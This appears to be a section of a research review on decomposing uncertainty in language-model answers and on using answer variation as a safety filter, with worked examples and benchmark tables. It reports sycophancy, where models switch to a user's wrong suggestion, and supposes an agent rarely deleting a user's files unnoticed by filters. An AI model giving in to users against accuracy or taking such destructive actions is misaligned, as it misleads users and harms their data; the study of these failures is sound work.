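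A less demanding standard needs only one answer per question. *Can we trust our models?* (2026) calls a model epistemically calibrated if, across all the questions where it predicts the same distribution over the chance of an outcome, the average of that distribution matches how often the outcome occurs. This catches a model that is right on average overall but wrong on the cases it marks as uncertain. But it can't check whether the reported uncertainty is correct. A model that mistook every fair coin for a bent one, and every bent coin for a fair one, would pass, because both groups land heads half the time.

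### Clarifying the question

Variation that comes from an ambiguous question should disappear once someone clarifies it. Hou, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *Decomposing Uncertainty for Large Language Models through Input Clarification Ensembling*, use this to estimate ambiguity without any training data from repeated answers. A language model writes several clarifications of the question, the model under test answers each clarified version ten times, and a program groups the answers by meaning. If C stands for the clarification, the entropy of all the answers together splits into two terms:

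H(answer) = I(answer; C) + average of H(answer | C)

Suppose the question "Who won the championship in 2024?" has two possible clarifications, football and basketball. The model always names the same football team, but splits its basketball answers evenly between two teams. Overall, the three teams get 50%, 25% and 25% of the answers, which gives an entropy of 1.04 nats. The average entropy after clarification is 0.35 nats. Hou and colleagues attribute the difference, 0.69 nats, to ambiguity and call it aleatoric. They attribute the other 0.35 nats to the model's ignorance.

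These labels are the reverse of those for an ensemble of models. Disagreement within an ensemble suggests ignorance, because models that had all learned the true distribution would agree. When researchers vary the clarification of the question instead, disagreement between the answers suggests ambiguity, since a perfectly clear question would leave nothing to clarify. In both cases, the mutual information measures the uncertainty attributed to whatever the researchers varied, and the remaining term contains all other uncertainty.

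That remaining term is therefore a mixture. Hou and colleagues acknowledge that it estimates ignorance only if ambiguity is the sole source of aleatoric uncertainty. Coin tosses break this assumption because the question "Will this coin land heads?" is unambiguous but the outcome is random. If a model's answers are evenly split for both of the gambler's coins, the method attributes all 0.69 nats to ignorance in both cases, although none of the uncertainty about the fair coin comes from ignorance. The remaining term also depends on the decoding settings, so *The Anatomy of Uncertainty in LLMs* separates three sources of uncertainty: ambiguous input, gaps in knowledge and the randomness of decoding.

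The ambiguity term can be wrong too. For example, the clarifying model might only reword a clear question about the capital of Vanuatu. If the model under test then answers Port Vila to one wording and Honiara to the other, the formula gives 0.69 nats of ambiguity. This is a simple case of the epistemic leakage that Nahum and colleagues describe.

Hou and colleagues tested how well the ambiguity term identified the ambiguous questions among 200 from AmbigQA. With GPT-3.5 Turbo answering and GPT-4 writing the clarifications, the AUROC was 0.717, compared with 0.549 for semantic entropy. It rose to 0.898 with clarifications written by people, so the main weakness was the clarifying model. Many ambiguities in AmbigQA become apparent only after reading Wikipedia, whereas AmbigInst is a set of instructions the researchers made obviously ambiguous. On AmbigInst, the AUROC was 0.813 with the model's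 clarifications.

### Degrees of similarity

Clarification ensembling treats two answers as either the same or different. *Fine-Grained Uncertainty Decomposition in Large Language Models* keeps the clarifications but measures similarity on a scale, so that "extremely high" and "somewhat high" temperatures count as partly alike. The method represents each answer's meaning as a list of numbers and puts the similarity of every pair of answers in a square matrix. Dividing the matrix by the number of answers gives it eigenvalues that are never negative and add up to 1, so they can replace the probabilities in the entropy formula. The result is the von Neumann entropy, a measure from quantum physics.

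With two answers whose similarity is s, the eigenvalues are (1 + s)/2 and (1 − s)/2. The table shows how the entropy changes.

| Similarity of the two answers | Eigenvalues | Entropy (nats) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 and 0 | 0 |
| 0.8 | 0.9 and 0.1 | 0.33 |
| 0 | 0.5 and 0.5 | 0.69 |

The ambiguity is the entropy of all the answers together minus the average entropy of the answers under each clarification. For example, the question "Who has won the most World Series in baseball?" could mean a team or a player. If the model always answers "the New York Yankees" when it means a team and "Yogi Berra" when it means a player, all of the uncertainty counts as ambiguity.

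The spectral method's largest gains were on AmbigInst. With Phi-4 (14 billion parameters), it detected ambiguity with an AUROC of 0.864, compared with 0.717 for clarification ensembling. On TriviaQA, its total uncertainty also predicted errors better than semantic entropy did, with an AUROC of 0.919 against 0.847. But semantic entropy used ten answers per question, while the spectral method used ten for each of up to ten clarifications, so the extra samples may explain some of that gain. The experiments tested only the ambiguity term and the total, not whether the epistemic term measures ignorance.

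### Finding the ambiguous words

A user can't tell from an ambiguity score alone what to clarify. Lee, Yoon and Lee (2026), in *Localizing Input Uncertainty Quantification for Large Language Models via Shapley Values*, divide the score among the phrases in a question. In one of their examples, a man in a suit walks into a bank, and the question is whether he went there to make a deposit. The man could be a customer or a robber, and the bank could be a financial institution or a riverbank.

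Suppose the four combinations are equally likely and the model answers yes only for a customer at a financial institution. The answers then have an entropy of 0.56 nats. Clarifying "the man" first removes 0.22 nats on average, and clarifying it second removes 0.35, so its contribution depends on the order. The Shapley value, a rule from game theory for dividing a shared payoff, averages each phrase's contribution over all orders. Each phrase gets 0.28 nats, and the two shares add up to the total entropy.

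The table compares how well these methods separate ambiguous from clear questions in AmbigQA, measured by AUROC. The last column gives results for the spectral method on Phi-4 and Llama 4 Maverick, and for the Shapley method on GPT-4 and GPT-5.4 mini.

| Model | Semantic entropy | Clarification ensembling | Extended method |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 0.549 | 0.717 | – |
| Phi-4 | 0.533 | 0.635 | 0.692 |
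| Llama 4 Maverick | 0.461 | 0.595 | 0.604 |
| GPT-4 | 0.572 | 0.607 | 0.658 |
| GPT-5.4 mini | – | 0.646 | 0.636 |

Clarification ensembling did worse in every later test than in the original, though it still beat semantic entropy wherever both were tested. Different prompts and clarifying models could explain part of the drop, as could chance, since an AUROC from 200 questions is typically off by about 0.04. The extensions add little on some models, but the Shapley method did much better on AmbiEnt, a set of ambiguous sentence pairs, scoring 0.777 with GPT-5.4 mini against 0.554 for clarification ensembling.

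Lee and colleagues also had a language model act as a user who revises an ambiguous question after seeing the scores. When the model saw a score for each phrase, its revisions changed 5.5 words on average and reduced the entropy of the answers by 0.04 nats. When it saw the single score from clarification ensembling, its revisions changed 6.8 words on average and increased the entropy by 0.06 nats. Knowing which phrase is ambiguous seems to help, but the reduction in entropy was small.

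### Reading the model's internal states

A model's internal activations contain information that never reaches its answers. In *Where Is Uncertainty Observed?*, Liang and colleagues list four places to look for uncertainty: the updates made by the model's components, the resulting hidden states, the token probabilities, and the distribution over meanings. Each after the first can be calculated from the one before it, given a rule for grouping replies by meaning, so each step can lose information but can't add any.

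Liang and colleagues give an example of a small model whose samples agreed on a wrong answer to a maths question, although its hidden state lay close to a direction associated with uncertainty. On an opinion question, the token probabilities were spread over many wordings of a single view, so the distribution over meanings was more informative. An earlier stage in producing an answer holds more information, but a later one may have already discarded what is irrelevant. Liang and colleagues deliberately set aside the distinction between aleatoric and epistemic uncertainty, so their account shows where a signal of uncertainty could be found but not which kind it is.

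*Uncertainty as Feature Gaps* does aim to isolate epistemic uncertainty, for questions that come with a passage to read. It starts from the KL divergence between the true distribution and the model's. Since nobody knows the true distribution, it substitutes the same model with the best possible prompt. Both versions turn hidden states into token probabilities with the same matrix W, which gives the bound

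KL ≤ 2 ‖W‖ × ‖h* − h‖

where h is the model's last hidden state and h* is the one it would have with the ideal prompt.

Finding the ideal prompt is infeasible, so the method estimates the distance between the hidden states from three features: whether the model relies on the passage rather than its memory, whether it understands the passage, and whether it avoids deliberately giving a wrong answer. Finding a direction in the activations for each feature requires only a small labelled sample. Scoring a reply then takes three dot products and no repeated sampling. The method improved the prediction rejection ratio by up to 0.13 over other methods trained on the same amount of labelled data.

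These results show that the score predicts errors, which is easier than separating the two kinds of uncertainty. Using only three features also loses the guarantee, because the method would miss a gap in any other feature. The substitute for the true distribution is also weak, because the ideal prompt has to be the same for every question and so can't contain every missing fact. Any ignorance that remains with that prompt becomes part of the substitute, and the method counts it as aleatoric. This matters less when the passage contains the answer.

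A classifier trained on a model's hidden states with labels of right and wrong learns to predict errors, whatever their cause. To train it to recognise the model's ignorance, researchers need the true distribution of answers for each training question, or at least an unbiased estimate of the model's distance from it. The product of errors from paired answers is such an estimate, so researchers could in principle use pairs to train a classifier on a large model's activations without retraining the model. Better labels may not be enough, however, since the probes that Tomov and colleagues trained on estimated true distributions still did poorly on questions with several right answers.

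### How the methods compare

| Method | What it needs | What it separates | Where researchers tested it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pair prediction | Two independent answers to each training question | Ignorance of the source from variation within the source | Pictures, small models on artificial tasks |
| Clarification ensembling and its extensions | A model that writes good clarifications, and up to about 100 samples per question | Ambiguity from everything else | Questions and instructions, with models up to GPT-5.4 mini |
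| Feature gaps | Access to activations and a small labelled sample | In theory, ignorance from all other uncertainty | Questions with a passage, scored only by correctness |

Users of commercial models can apply only clarification ensembling, its extensions, and comparisons between models, because the other methods need access to the model's activations or training. Measuring disagreement between models does not detect ignorance that the models share.

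Pair prediction is the only one of these methods that would tell the gambler's two coins apart, and it has the clearest guarantee, but it has the least evidence from realistic language tasks. Researchers could test it better with existing data, such as ChaosNLI's 100 labels per sentence pair. They could fine-tune a large model on two labels per sentence pair and use the other 98 to check whether V matches the model's actual error.

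## What variation can support as a safety signal

Nobody has yet shown that a method can reliably separate a large model's ignorance from the other causes of variation in its answers. A system can still act on the variation by flagging a statement as possibly false, declining to answer, asking the user what they meant, or passing the case to a person.

Flagging variable answers helps as long as wrong answers vary more than right ones on average. Declining to answer and passing cases on also require a threshold that lets few enough errors through. Asking the user to clarify helps only if the question is ambiguous, which "What is the capital of Australia?" is not. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense recommend different remedies for the two kinds of uncertainty, but a system can follow that advice only if it can tell which kind it faces. Their suggestion to abstain when the uncertainty is aleatoric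 seems wrong for questions with several right answers, since the system could give any of them.

### A threshold on 1,000 questions

Suppose a model answers 1,000 questions, and a system holds back an answer for a person to check whenever the entropy of the model's answer distribution is above 0.4 nats. With two possible answers, the entropy reaches that level when the less common one makes up about 14% of the samples. The counts in the table are invented, on the assumption that the system draws enough samples to measure each entropy accurately.

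| | Up to 0.4 nats | 0.4 to 0.8 | Above 0.8 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One right answer, model right | 600 | 40 | 20 | 660 |
| One right answer, model wrong | 50 | 40 | 50 | 140 |
| Several right answers, model right | 60 | 60 | 50 | 170 |
| Several right answers, model wrong | 10 | 10 | 10 | 30 |
| All questions | 720 | 150 | 130 | 1,000 |

The system withholds 280 answers, and 110 of them are wrong. A person who checked 280 answers at random would find about 48 errors. The model's error rate is 17% across all the questions and 8.3% among the 720 answers the system releases.

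The other 170 withheld answers are false alarms. Questions with several right answers make up a fifth of the total but account for 110 of the false alarms. The system withholds 65% of the right answers to such questions, compared with 9% of the right answers to the others. For example, if a model named each Civil War faction half the time, the system would withhold its answer even though both answers are right.

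The system also misses 60 errors, mostly on questions where the model gives the same wrong answer in nearly every sample. A lower threshold would catch some of them but also cause more false alarms. Only a threshold that withholds every answer would catch errors with zero entropy.

Whether the filter is worth using depends on how much an error costs. Suppose a check costs $10 and always finds the error if there is one. Checking an answer is then worthwhile if the chance of an error times its cost is more than $10. The chance of an error is 8% for the answers that pass, 33% in the middle column and 46% in the highest. The filter is therefore useful only if an error costs between about $22 and $120, because below that range no answer is worth checking and above it every answer is.

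### The same threshold after post-training

Suppose post-training halves the entropy of the answers to every question without changing which answers are right, and the threshold stays at 0.4 nats. Only the questions whose answers had more than 0.8 nats of entropy before will still exceed it.

| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Answers withheld | 280 | 130 |
| Errors caught | 110 | 60 |
| Errors missed | 60 | 110 |
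| False alarms, one right answer | 60 | 20 |
| False alarms, several right answers | 110 | 50 |
| Share of withheld answers that are wrong | 39% | 46% |
| Share of passed answers that are wrong | 8.3% | 12.6% |

The filter now misses nearly twice as many errors, but the people who check the withheld answers would probably think it had improved, because they would see fewer false alarms and a higher share of real errors. The AUROC wouldn't reveal the problem either, because halving every entropy leaves the ranking of the answers unchanged.

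Lowering the threshold to 0.2 nats would restore the original counts, but the system would need more samples. An 80/20 split has an entropy of 0.50 nats, and halving that entropy gives a split of about 93/7. Ten samples all agree 11% of the time with the 80/20 split and 48% of the time with the 93/7 split. Real post-training also doesn't shrink every entropy by the same factor. In Liu's tests on TruthfulQA, post-training left Qwen3-14B with a single group of answers on 28.5% of the questions, and a lower threshold can't recover the lost variation on those questions.

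### Telling the filter which questions are ambiguous

A filter that recognised questions with several right answers could avoid many of the false alarms. Staliūnaitė and colleagues tested this in June 2026 with five models of 7 to 14 billion parameters. For each question they took one greedy answer and ten samples at temperature 1, and calculated three kinds of features:

- six uncertainty scores, including semantic entropy and semantic energy;
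- statistics about the groups of answers, such as the number of groups and the gap between the two largest;
- the model's internal states at the last token of its answer.

They trained a classifier to estimate the probability, a, that a question is ambiguous. In their main design, two small networks then predict errors, one specialised in clear questions and the other in ambiguous ones:

error score = (1 − a) × score for clear questions + a × score for ambiguous questions

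A second design uses one network and shifts its score in proportion to a. The table shows prediction rejection ratios for the main design with Qwen3-14B, where 0 is random and 1 is perfect. In the last column, yes-or-no ambiguity labels replace the classifier's estimate. Human annotators provided the labels for AmbigQA, and a language model provided them for TriviaQA.

| Dataset and scores | No ambiguity information | Estimated ambiguity | Labelled ambiguity |
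|---|---|---|---|
| AmbigQA, semantic entropy | 0.421 | 0.513 | 0.471 |
| AmbigQA, all six scores | 0.555 | 0.571 | 0.575 |
| TriviaQA, semantic entropy | 0.641 | 0.759 | 0.673 |
| TriviaQA, all six scores | 0.787 | 0.795 | 0.788 |
| TriviaQA, iterative prompting | 0.204 | 0.568 | 0.196 |

Ambiguity information helped semantic entropy a lot, but it added little once the detector had all six scores. The estimates often helped more than the labels, which Staliūnaitė and colleagues suggest is because a probability carries more information than a yes-or-no label. That doesn't easily explain the last row, where the labels didn't help at all and the estimates nearly tripled the score. The classifier may have partly learned to recognise hard questions, and difficulty would predict errors whether or not the questions are ambiguous.

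One example is the question "How many levels are there in Pac-Man?", which has two accepted answers, 256 and 21. A detector based only on semantic entropy estimated a 74% chance that the model's answer was wrong, while the ambiguity-aware version estimated almost none. Yet the classifier barely distinguished this question from one about the number of lines in a sonnet, giving them ambiguity probabilities of 0.53 and 0.44.

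In the last row, the method of Yadkori and colleagues, which uses iterative prompting to isolate the model's ignorance, scored only 0.014 on AmbigQA, where isolating ignorance should matter most. All these results may be slightly optimistic, because the researchers chose their settings on the same questions they used for the AmbigQA and TriviaQA results.

### Training models to state their uncertainty

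Instead of inferring uncertainty from samples, a developer can train a model to express it. Guo, Gu and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs Should Express Uncertainty Explicitly*, tried two ways of doing this with reinforcement learning. In one, the model states a confidence p after its answer, and the reward is

2p − p² if the answer is right, and −p² if it is wrong

If a model states confidence p in an answer that has a chance q of being right, its average reward is 2pq − p², which is highest when p equals q. For a model that is right 70% of the time, the average reward is 0.49 if it states 70% and 0.40 if it states 100%.

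Across five sets of factual questions, the average gap between stated confidence and accuracy fell from 0.357 to 0.036 after training. The share of wrong answers that the model gave with a stated confidence above 50% fell from 88.5% to 3.2%, while the share of exactly right answers rose slightly, from 24.5% to 27.4%. Adjusting the original model's confidence with a fitted temperature did much less, and at least 53% of its wrong answers still had a confidence above 50%.

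Guo and colleagues call wrong answers with confidence above 50% "epistemic" errors and the rest "aleatoric". These names don't match the usual definitions, because a wrong answer to a factual question comes from missing knowledge even when the model's confidence is low.

In the other method, the model writes a marker that means "uncertain" during its reasoning. A right answer scores 5 without the marker and 3.5 with it, while a wrong one scores −2 without it and 0 with it. Using the marker raises the expected score when the chance of an error is above 43%. A small classifier uses the model's internal states around the marker to decide whether to search for more information. Training raised the share of wrong answers that triggered a search from 15% to 88%. In the main comparison, about 80% of the answers that triggered a search were wrong, but this is less impressive given that 53% of all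 the answers were wrong.

Both signals were useful for deciding when to search. When it used stated confidence to decide, the system searched on 48% of questions and got 41.6% exactly right, compared with 28.4% for the original model when it searched on every question. The two systems use different versions of the model, so better-timed searches may not explain the whole gain.

The main comparisons don't include semantic entropy, so these results don't show that trained statements of confidence are better than sampling. Sampling requires no training, and the evidence for it covers many more models. Without training, stated confidence did worse than semantic entropy on maths and on questions with several right answers, and Guo and colleagues didn't test whether training fixes that.

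Stated confidence takes one reply instead of ten, and it can be low even when the model would give the same wrong answer every time. Training can therefore target confident errors directly. However, Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense warn that stated confidence depends on the wording of the prompt and mixes a model's knowledge with its ability to express that knowledge.

### Variation and giving in to the user

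Variation also helps predict whether a model will change its answer when a user disagrees. *It's Not Always Sycophancy* (Guo, Yan and colleagues, 2026) tested this with seven models on medical, economics and business questions. Sycophancy is a model's tendency to agree with the user at the expense of accuracy.

They first asked each question with ten options and measured the entropy of the model's choices, using 100 samples for the open models and 50 for GPT-5.4. They then asked it again with four options. After the model chose one, they suggested a fifth option that was always wrong and asked the model to make a final choice between the two. The table shows how often the models switched.

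| Questions | Average, zero entropy | Average, some variation | GPT-5.4, zero entropy | GPT-5.4, some variation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Medical diagnosis | 29% | 40% | 17% | 18% |
| Medical treatment | 25% | 35% | 10% | 16% |
| Economics | 10% | 38% | 6% | 22% |
| Business | 16% | 30% | 14% | 30% |

The size of the effect differs greatly between models. On the economics questions, Llama 3.3 70B switched 7% of the time when its samples had all agreed and 77% when they hadn't. On the business questions, Olmo 3.1 32B switched about 5% of the time whether or not its samples had all agreed. Models also switched more often when they had often chosen the suggested option themselves, and they generally switched more often when the prompt attributed that option to an expert.

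Guo and colleagues conclude that earlier tests overestimated sycophancy by including answer switches caused by the model's uncertainty. They attribute switching to sycophancy when entropy is zero and to epistemic uncertainty otherwise. This division is too simple, because a tendency to agree with users could also affect the questions on which answers vary, and hard questions might cause both variation and switching. They also tested only instruction-tuned models, so the results can't show how much of the switching comes from post-training.

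Variation in a model's answers is of fairly modest use to a safety filter. If the answers already varied before a user objected, the model changing its answer afterward is weak evidence that the user is right. But even when the samples agreed, the models accepted a wrong suggestion 10% to 29% of the time on average, so agreement doesn't mean that a model will keep its answer. The test used only wrong suggestions, so it can't show whether variation makes a model more likely to accept a correct one.

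### How often current models guess

A model can also signal uncertainty by declining to answer. *AA-Omniscience* (2025) introduced a set of difficult factual questions that the benchmarking firm Artificial Analysis uses to test this. The firm's "hallucination rate" is how often a model gives a wrong answer when it doesn't know the right one. The October figures come from *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1* (2026) and the November figures from *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026).

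| Model | Date in 2026 | Guessing rate |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 4 Argon | October | 4% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | October | 11% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | October | 50% |
| GPT-6 Astra | October | 50% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | November | 55% |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | November | 59% |

The OpenAI and Anthropic models ran at maximum reasoning effort. Gemini 4 Carbon answered 58% of the questions correctly and would give roughly 140 wrong answers on a set of 3,000. A model with the same accuracy and a guessing rate of 59% would give about 740.

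These rates measure abstention, not variation. According to Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology*, each model gets each of the 3,000 questions only once, so the test can't show whether a model's answer would change on a second try. A model that always declines and one that always gives the same wrong answer both have zero entropy, but their guessing rates are 0% and 100%.

Anyone who plans to filter answers by entropy can use the rates to see how many wrong answers would reach the filter, but not how many it would catch. A model that often declines to answer might do so mainly on questions where its answers would otherwise have varied. The few errors left would then mostly be wrong answers that it repeats across samples, which an entropy filter misses. Nobody seems to have tested this on these models.

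### What to check before relying on a threshold

The most important figure is the error rate among the answers that pass, which a deployer can estimate only with labelled cases from the actual task. If 25 of 300 passed answers are wrong, the error rate is 8.3%, give or take about 3 percentage points. Even if none are wrong, the true rate could be as high as 1%. Checking only the withheld answers would miss every confident error.

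The deployer should also have people mark which of these questions have more than one acceptable answer, and compare the false-alarm rates for the two groups. In the example of 1,000 questions, the rate was 65% for questions with more than one acceptable answer and 9% for the others. With a gap that large, it may be better to reword the questions, accept any of the right answers, or apply the filter only to questions with one right answer.

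A variation threshold that suits one model may be useless for another. Guo, Yan and colleagues found that Gemma 3 27B chose the same option in every sample on about 90% of questions in some tests, while other models did so on only 20% to 30%. Variation also depends on the task. GPT-5.4's choices varied on about 10% of the economics questions and nearly half of the business ones.

New versions of the same model need new checks. In September, Artificial Analysis (2026) reported that the guessing rate had fallen from 92% for GPT-5.6 Sol to 51% for GPT-6 Astra. That change was in how often the model abstains, but variation could change as abruptly. According to *Google continues to accelerate its release cadence with Gemini 4 Neon* (2026), Gemini 4 Neon was Google's fourth model in seven weeks, so a company that always uses the latest version might have to repeat its checks every few weeks.

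The decoding settings have to stay the same as well. In the earlier example about Australia's capital, the model's answers had an entropy of 0.80 nats at temperature 1 and 0.35 nats at temperature 0.5, so a threshold of 0.4 would withhold the answer at temperature 1 and pass it at 0.5. Some providers ignore the temperature a user requests, so the deployer should confirm that changing it has an effect.

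### Variation as a cheap first filter

The best argument for using variation is that it is easy to measure. Anyone who can send a model the same question ten times can measure it, without having access to the model's weights or training anything. Labelled cases are needed only to choose and check the threshold. An ambiguity classifier needs labelled training questions and sometimes the model's activations, and reliable stated confidence may need extra post-training. Sampling ten answers takes about ten times as much compute as generating one, but a system can reserve it for the most important questions.

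A first filter can be useful even if it misses some errors. In the invented example, it halved the error rate among the answers that passed, and 28% of all answers had to be checked. Real results could be similar where most questions have one right answer and most of the model's errors vary between samples, as in the original tests of semantic entropy. Relying on the filter also requires either moderate stakes or a further check on the answers that pass, such as a search or a comparison with another developer's model.

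Variation is much less useful for detecting rare harmful actions. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense cite work by Serrano and colleagues showing that frontier models can take actions at very low probabilities, which standard calibration measures don't detect. If an agent deletes a user's files once in 1,000 runs, that possibility adds less than 0.01 nats to the entropy of its actions. Ten samples would have about a 1% chance of including a deletion, and about 3,000 samples would be needed for a 95% chance of seeing at least one.
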